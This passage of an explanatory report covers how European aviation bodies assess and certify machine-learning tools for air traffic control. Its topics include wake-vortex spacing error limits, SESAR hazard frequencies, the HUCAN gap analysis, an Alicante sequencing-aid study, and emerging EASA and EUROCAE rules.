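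De Petris and colleagues publish no measured error rates for any of the three tools, but *Dynamic Pairwise Wake Vortex Separations for Arrivals Using Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Frigerio, De Visscher and colleagues, 2022) reports some for Paris. The team used laser measurements of the wakes of about 24,000 flights. One model predicts when both vortices will have drifted out of a box around the following aircraft's path, and the other predicts when they will have weakened enough. The team trained the models on 2016 data and tested them on 2017 data. The drift model's error rate stayed below its 3% target in every crosswind band assessed, and the tool could shorten the separation for more than half of the flights, with an average reduction of 9 seconds.

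Testing on a later year gives better evidence than the random draw used for climb and descent. However, the tool applies the shorter of the two models' times, and Frigerio and colleagues report each model's errors separately. A model that underestimates is more likely to produce the shorter time, so the combined tool's errors also need to be measured.

### Choosing the target error rate

A tool that never erred would need buffers so large that it would save no time. De Petris and colleagues let the provider set the target rate, subject to the authority's agreement, and suggest deriving it from current operations so that the airport stays at least as safe as it is today. Frigerio and colleagues did this for Paris. They found a vortex inside the box for 3% of pairs flying at the existing distance minimum, and set 3% as the target.

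That 3% is an average over all winds. Frigerio and colleagues call it conservative because the rate is higher in light wind. But the rate must then be below average in some other conditions, most likely strong crosswinds, and the tool may let it rise to 3% there. Those landings would be riskier than they are now, though no riskier than today's average landing. An authority could reasonably accept this, but the phrase "as safe as today" does not make the added risk clear.

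COAST uses light wind as its baseline. For each aircraft type, developers calculate the time separations that the distance minimum produces in light wind, then find the values below which 1%, 10% and 50% of them fall. In any wind, at most 1%, 10% and 50% of pairs may have time separations below the respective values. Under today's distance minimum, strong headwinds give pairs more time than in light wind, and time-based separation removes this extra time. The corresponding safety criterion allows this because it compares the risk of a wake encounter with the risk in the worst conditions that today's minima are designed for.

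EASA lists nine safety criteria for COAST, all measured as risk per approach. De Petris and colleagues expect COAST to increase landings at busy times by up to 5% in light wind, and by more in strong wind. If the risk per approach stayed the same, an airport would therefore have more incidents a year. The SESAR Joint Undertaking also lists as a safety issue that milder wake encounters may become more frequent as separations shrink.

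An error rate does not show how large the errors are. Under a 2% limit, two pairs in a hundred may be too close, whether by one second or thirty. COAST's three limits control the distribution of errors better than a single limit would, but they do not cap how bad the worst 1% of cases may be. The radar minimum keeps the mark from being closer than 3 nautical miles (or 2.5), even if a pair needs 4.6. This helps to prevent a collision, but the following aircraft could still meet a dangerous wake.

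### From error rates to hazards

The SESAR assessment considers three kinds of accident: loss of control in a wake, mid-air collision and runway collision. Under its criteria for delivering the separation, unsafe events such as an imminent collision, or a pair that is too close without anyone managing it, may be no more likely per approach than in current operations. For failures it sets numerical limits:

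| Event | Tolerable frequency per approach | At an airport with 135,000 landings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Separation at risk, but controllers recover it with a shortfall of at most 0.5 nautical miles (for each of four causes) | 2 × 10⁻³ | Two every three days |
| Shortfall of more than 0.5 nautical miles (for each of four causes) | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | Five or six a year |
| Marks missing for several or all aircraft, but controllers recover the separation | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | About two a month |
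| Marks wrong without anyone noticing, with a shortfall of more than 0.5 nautical miles | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | One every four years |

The limit for wrong marks is 20 times stricter than the limit for other large shortfalls because one fault can affect many aircraft before anyone notices. If the tool uses the wrong wind while separating by distance, controllers will see one follower after another catching up with the aircraft ahead, but when it separates by time, they have little to compare the marks with. All four limits cover only wake turbulence because SESAR did not yet have figures for mid-air collision.

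COAST's 1% limit is 5,000 times looser than 2 × 10⁻⁶, but the two limits apply to different events. Under COAST, a pair spaced one second below the reference time is an error, whereas the hazard occurs only when the spacing is half a nautical mile too short, or about 14 seconds at 130 knots. COAST's rate also assumes that the follower flies exactly on the mark, but controllers usually leave extra room.

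To connect the figures, a provider would need to know how often errors are that large. If the models used up the whole 1% and controllers left no extra room, only one error in 5,000 could be that large. The hazard concerns corrupted marks, but a trained model can also misplace a mark without any fault in the software. The following aircraft meets the same wake in both cases, so it makes sense to hold both kinds of error to the same limit.

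Testing can hardly show this, because by the reasoning behind the 149 landings, showing a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ would take about 1.5 million approaches without a case, or 11 years of landings at the airport in the table. The rest of the argument has to come from the fixed rules, the controllers and the quality of the software. EASA expects the tool to need software assurance level 3, one level stricter than for the climb and descent module, though each provider must confirm this locally.

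*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026) proposes a certification process for models that predict a number and relates it, where possible, to the standard processes for conventional components. The proposed framework is meant to be general, so each provider would still have to show how its own error rates relate to hazards.

### After the tool enters service

SESAR's assessment requires the tool to alert controllers when the wind differs significantly from the wind it used, or when an aircraft's speed departs from the expected profile. These alerts catch bad inputs and unusual flights, but they do not measure whether the models still meet their target error rate. De Petris and colleagues' framework does not cover live monitoring, installation in the controllers' system, or learning during operation. If an airline changed its approach procedure, a model that met its limits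 on past landings could start to exceed them without the framework detecting it.

EUROCONTROL's *Optimised Runway Occupancy Time Spacing on final approach* (2023) explains how to set spacing based on how long aircraft take to leave the runway, and requires regular checks that this time has not changed. It also adopts the idea of coverage, requiring any learned predictor of that time to come with a description of the conditions in which it is reliable. For rare aircraft types, airports keep their standard spacing.

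It is unclear how many airports use COAST. EUROCONTROL does not appear to have named an airport where controllers rely on marks from COAST's models. London Heathrow has separated arrivals by time since 2015, and the ATM Master Plan, Europe's programme for modernising air traffic management, gave national authorities until January 2024 to publish procedures for time-based separation, but airports can separate aircraft by time without a trained model. In 2024, EUROCONTROL said that retraining at each airport "remains a constraint". Each new airport needs its own training data, coverage functions and safety assessment, because good results at one airport do not show that the models will stay within their limits at another with different winds, runways and airlines.

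## 2023 to 2026: a wider assessment method and common European rules

The climb predictor and spacing tool projects adapted a method written for conventional systems, each in its own way. Since 2023, European organisations have worked on methods and rules that any such project could follow.

### The Expanded Safety Reference Material

EUROCONTROL's Innovation Hub, its research centre near Paris, spent several years combining assessments that had needed separate methods into one, the Expanded Safety Reference Material. It builds on the SESAR safety reference material and adds drones and the safety support assessment. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Eurocontrol publishes expanded safety reference material to address U-space and safety support*, it can be used for changes to a functional system under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, SESAR research projects and EUROCONTROL's generic safety cases.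 It can also be used under Regulation (EU) 2021/664, which governs U-space, the airspace where drones fly with the help of digital services such as automated flight authorisation.

Unmanned Airspace's *Eurocontrol publishes guidance on performing airspace risk assessments* explains that analysts start with safety criteria, write a specification that would satisfy them, and then derive safety requirements that would meet the specification. For a spacing tool, the criterion might be that the tool makes wake encounters no more likely per approach. The specification might limit how often two aircraft in a pair are closer than their required distance, and one requirement would be a limit on the error in the marks.

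The material covers both kinds of provider, so a weather company that forecasts wind with machine learning and the control centre that uses its forecasts can follow the same method.

EASA reviewed the material and issued a letter describing its advantages and limitations. One limitation is that the assessment covers only the "pre-industrial and standardisation phase", before a manufacturer builds the product and a provider installs it. This matters more for a learned component than for a conventional one. COAST's models for an airport do not exist until developers train them on that airport's records. The expanded material can help a project choose an error limit of 1% or 2%, but the coverage checks, the final tests and the evidence that a trained model stays within that limit all come after the phase that the assessment covers.

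EUROCONTROL probably published the expanded material in 2023. *NPA 2021-14 General overview*, Engelstad's EASA slides on draft U-space guidance, had already named it as a reference method. EASA issued the final guidance, *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2021/664*, in December 2022, and shortly afterwards Unmanned Airspace still described the expanded material as "soon-to-be-published". EUROCONTROL does not appear to have announced a later edition or added rules specific to learned components. SAM does not seem to have a machine learning edition either, and SKYbrary described the same three steps in July 2025 as before. Individual cases and EASA's guidance have instead extended safety assessment to machine learning.

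### Where SESAR's research methods fall short of EASA's guidance

Research projects in SESAR must follow the SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking's *Project Handbook* (2022), but a team can satisfy the handbook and still lack evidence that EASA will ask for later. The HUCAN project looked for these gaps from September 2023 to February 2026, with just under €1 million in funding from the SESAR Joint Undertaking.

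In *HUCAN*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues compared the handbook's December 2024 edition with the second issue of EASA's concept paper. They used a checklist to work through five topics (operational concept, safety, security, human factors and ethics), noting differences in objectives, documents, participants and timing. They then drafted preliminary guidelines, a toolkit and a plan for further work based on those differences. They compared only objectives, and left certification specifications and the means of complying with them to EASA.

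On safety, they found that EASA gives detailed AI-specific guidance and lets developers define their own performance measures. SESAR provides predefined measures and more practical tools, including the success and failure approaches, but leaves compliance to the judgement of providers' safety managers. On security, SESAR does not accept high residual risk (the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place) and requires a written justification for medium risk, whereas EASA sets no strict thresholds. EASA wants developers to validate AI-specific security controls early, while SESAR does most of its testing near the end. SESAR's methods for human factors are more mature.

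Lanzi and colleagues observe that learning assurance, the core of EASA's guidance, does not appear to have a direct counterpart in SESAR's framework. This gap lies outside the five topics, but it is the one that matters most here. HUCAN did not fill it, and its toolbox contains no method for learning assurance because other groups had recently developed many. That is sensible, but a project using the toolbox must still find its methods for data, training and model testing elsewhere.

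The toolbox links each method to technology readiness levels, which run from basic principles (1) to proven operation (9), or to a matching scale for how ready a system is for its users. SESAR typically hands research over to industry at around level 6, when a prototype has been demonstrated in realistic conditions.

| Method | Levels at which HUCAN would use it |
|---|---|
| Broad scan for safety and security issues | 1 to 6 |
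| Computer simulation of people and equipment interacting | 2 to 9 |
| SESAR's security risk assessment | 2 to 6 |
| Failure analysis and structured hazard brainstorming | 3 to 6 |
| Analysis of responsibility and liability | 4 to 9 |
| Simulation with real operators | 5 to 9 |

Several of these methods stop at level 6, close to the point where EASA's letter says the expanded material stops.

The guidelines mostly add entries to documents that SESAR projects already write. Teams would describe the operational design domain in the concept and technical specification, add measures of trust and teamwork to human performance assessments, and add AI-specific assets and threats to the security catalogues. Defining the domain early would take little work and could prevent awkward decisions later. For example, if the climb and descent team had written down its domain, it would have had to either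 exclude "yo-yo" flights in operation or keep them in the test data.

An expert group that included EASA, developers and researchers endorsed the comparison, but developers said the process was hard to apply. They asked for operating instructions and a better fit with industrial validation. The endorsement is evidence that specialists find the work useful, but HUCAN took no system through certification, so it does not show that a project following the guidelines would reach approval sooner.

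### A test on an aircraft sequencing aid

Two of HUCAN's researchers developed the approach further with a human factors specialist. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, judge a design in ten areas: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, and societal and environmental sustainability. In a seven-step cycle, assessors

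1. set objectives, scope and criteria;
2. describe the people, procedures and equipment;
3. list conditions that vary, from ordinary sensor errors to extreme weather;
4. build critical scenarios from them;
5. assess each area;
6. rate each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, and weigh the ratings together;
7. improve the assessment if the results are too uncertain.

If the evidence cannot separate two ratings, the area receives both.

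They tried seven of the ten areas on the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a prototype for tower controllers at Alicante, a single-runway airport in Spain. A trained model predicts how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands. A conventional optimisation program then uses the predictions, taxi times and departure slots to propose an order for landings and take-offs. When the order changes, the affected entries blink on the controller's display. The controller accepts the change by following the new order and rejects it by clearing a different aircraft. If the controller does nothing for ten seconds, the blinking stops and the new order stays.

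Silence therefore counts as acceptance, and one of the critical scenarios depends on this. An arriving aircraft is first in the sequence, with a departing aircraft waiting beside the runway. The tool calculates that there is time for the departure to go first and swaps the two while the controller is looking elsewhere. The controller returns to the display, hesitates over the unfamiliar order, and clears the departure late. By then the arriving aircraft is close and has to abandon its landing. A wrong prediction makes this more likely, but it can happen even if the prediction was right. A failure analysis of the model alone would miss the case where the prediction was right, which is a good reason to assess the controller and the tool together.

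The assessment used hazard brainstorming, a review against 95 human factors requirements, an interview with a company director, and eight simulator sessions with tower controllers. Stroeve and colleagues estimate that the simulation work took about 90 days for eight people, compared with one to five days for each of the other methods. If everyone worked throughout, the simulations accounted for around nine-tenths of the effort.

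By the final prototype, the ratings for safety, resilience, human factors and accountability had narrowed to tolerable or acceptable. Liability and responsibility could still be unacceptable, partly because a controller might be held liable for following bad advice. The design team accepted every recommendation, including an indicator of how certain the tool is and better training on when it may be unreliable. Stroeve and colleagues concluded that the prototype was not ready for tests in live operation.

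The safety rating is less well supported than it looks. The main safeguard is that controllers will notice a wrong sequence, but nobody knows how reliably they do. Stroeve and colleagues leave testing this, by giving controllers wrong sequences, to future work. The developers trained the prediction model on about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic, with roughly 10,000 landings, and then tried the tool in a simulator. Real pilots and wind may differ from those in the training data and the simulator. The study set no numerical error limits like COAST's, and Stroeve and colleagues describe its results as mainly qualitative.

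The study shows that the cycle can identify useful design changes before a tool becomes expensive to alter. It did not compare the cycle with other assessment methods, so it cannot show that a team using SESAR's existing material would have missed these changes. The framework excludes models that keep learning in operation, and Stroeve and colleagues did not study generative AI.

### Whether the older methods are enough

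Stroeve and colleagues argue that traditional functional hazard assessment produces requirements and assurance levels but cannot establish in detail whether a particular automated operation is safe. Fault trees and similar techniques were developed for physical components that break, and they fit software, people and learned components less well. Lanzi and colleagues similarly object that certification has relied on checking fixed rules in systems that behave predictably.

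EUROCONTROL and EASA have chosen to build on the older methods. The success approach already covers more than failures, and learning assurance adds evidence about the model to an otherwise standard safety assessment. Stroeve and colleagues, who criticise the older methods, still use failure analysis and hazard brainstorming among other methods, and they acknowledge that the limitations they describe also affect systems without AI.

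The criticism fits the climb and descent case well, since the failure analysis there found only familiar degraded modes and gave no error rates. It fits the spacing tool less well, because that project could measure errors against SESAR's criteria for normal operation. Both cases mainly lacked evidence about the trained model, which a broader list of performance areas does not supply.

### Which approval a spacing tool would need

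A provider's safety assessment covers the change to its own service. Since 2023, Regulation (EU) 2023/1768 has added rules for the equipment itself, with three routes:

| Route | Equipment | Who vouches for the design |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Supports communication between controllers and pilots, or helps controllers separate aircraft or prevent collisions | EASA |
| Declaration of design compliance | Generates, sends or receives data or signals for communication, navigation or surveillance, such as a radar | An approved design organisation |
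| Statement of compliance | Most other equipment, including flow management systems | The provider or an approved design organisation |

A spacing tool with a learned component would most likely need a certificate. Controllers could not apply time-based separation without its marks, so the tool is part of how they separate aircraft, even if it only advises. The climb and descent predictor, which feeds flight planning and flow management, would fall under a statement of compliance. The Alicante aid is harder to classify because it proposes an order and leaves separation to the controller, but a bad order can bring two aircraft together on the runway.

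Local training complicates certification, because the manufacturer of a tool like COAST cannot submit one finished design that covers every airport. EASA could certify the software and the training procedure, and treat each set of trained parameters as local data that the provider verifies. Or it could treat each new model as a change to the certified design. The first option would make it cheaper to add airports and retrain models, but would rely more on the provider's tests. The second would let EASA examine each model more closely, but might discourage providers from retraining outdated models.

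### ED-324, a standard for machine learning constituents

A manufacturer also needs an accepted way to show that the learned part meets its requirements. EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, are jointly developing one, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. Its unit of assurance is the *machine learning constituent*, which is one or more trained models and the software or hardware that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs.

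System engineers set the constituent's requirements and assurance level through the same processes as for other parts of a system. Developers then follow steps specific to machine learning, from data requirements to verification of the trained model. Finally, programmers turn the model into software for the target computer under existing standards, such as ED-109A for ground systems. The new machine learning steps cover the stage between a system requirement and a program, where conventional traceability fails.

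Much depends on where engineers draw the constituent's boundary. For climb and descent, the constituent could contain the neural network and the code that prepares its ten inputs, and Curtain's check on each prediction could be ordinary software outside it. The boundary is less clear for COAST, because its coverage functions are simple rules but developers derive them from data. An error in these functions would let the tool use a model where it is unreliable, so the data behind them arguably needs the same scrutiny as the models' data, even if the functions sit outside the constituent.

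Lanzi and colleagues warn against applying requirements written for supervised learning to newer techniques. Generative models can produce false information, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, can produce unplanned behaviour. Both EUROCONTROL cases used supervised learning, so the warning does not directly apply to them.

It is unclear whether the standard had been published by December 2026. Lanzi and colleagues called it forthcoming, and *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol* (Corry, 2026) still listed it among "emerging standards" in mid-November. EUROCAE and SAE control the text. EUROCONTROL's visible role has been to include the standard in the discussions at that event.

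### EASA's rules for AI

EASA's concept paper is non-binding guidance. The binding rules will come from rulemaking task RMT.0742. One reason for the task is the EU's AI Act. Stroeve and colleagues explain that the Act amended aviation law so that rules for air traffic management must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data governance, human oversight and accuracy.

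EASA published its first proposal in November 2025. It contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and applies to systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA chose technology-neutral requirements that apply across aviation, including air traffic management, instead of amending each sector's rules.

Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had still not published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual sectors. An air traffic control provider will learn only then how those standards fit with its existing duties under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, and how much evidence a tool like COAST will need. In the meantime, a provider can use the concept paper as a guide to what EASA expects,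 but meeting the paper's objectives does not guarantee approval.

In June 2026 EASA released a new issue of the concept paper that goes beyond the current rules. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules) and Level 3, EASA's term for advanced automation. At Level 3 the human user may be remote or absent. That would remove a safeguard for both the spacing tool and the Alicante aid, which rely on a controller to see that something is wrong and overrule them.

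### FLY AI 2026

Certification was still an obstacle when EUROCONTROL held its FLY AI event at the Innovation Hub on 12 and 13 November 2026. EASA moderated discussions with EUROCAE and a Thales AI laboratory on what Corry calls the "critical hurdles of certifying AI systems".

Speakers at other sessions were more confident. Paul Bosman, EUROCONTROL's head of ATM infrastructure, said that aviation had spent five years "demystifying" AI and was now moving towards practical benefits. Organisations including the Austrian provider Austro Control described moving prototypes from simulation into live airport and airspace operations. In July, Stroeve and colleagues had written that AI-based systems were not in operational use in control rooms or cockpits, apart from aids that are not critical to safety, such as weather prediction. Both accounts can be true if the live tools, like many of those on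 show, forecast delays or analyse data and are not used to keep aircraft separated.

Participants also worked on a revision of *The FLY AI Report*, which called for faster adoption of AI in 2020. EUROCONTROL plans to publish the revision in the first quarter of 2027 as a strategic reference for AI in European air traffic management.
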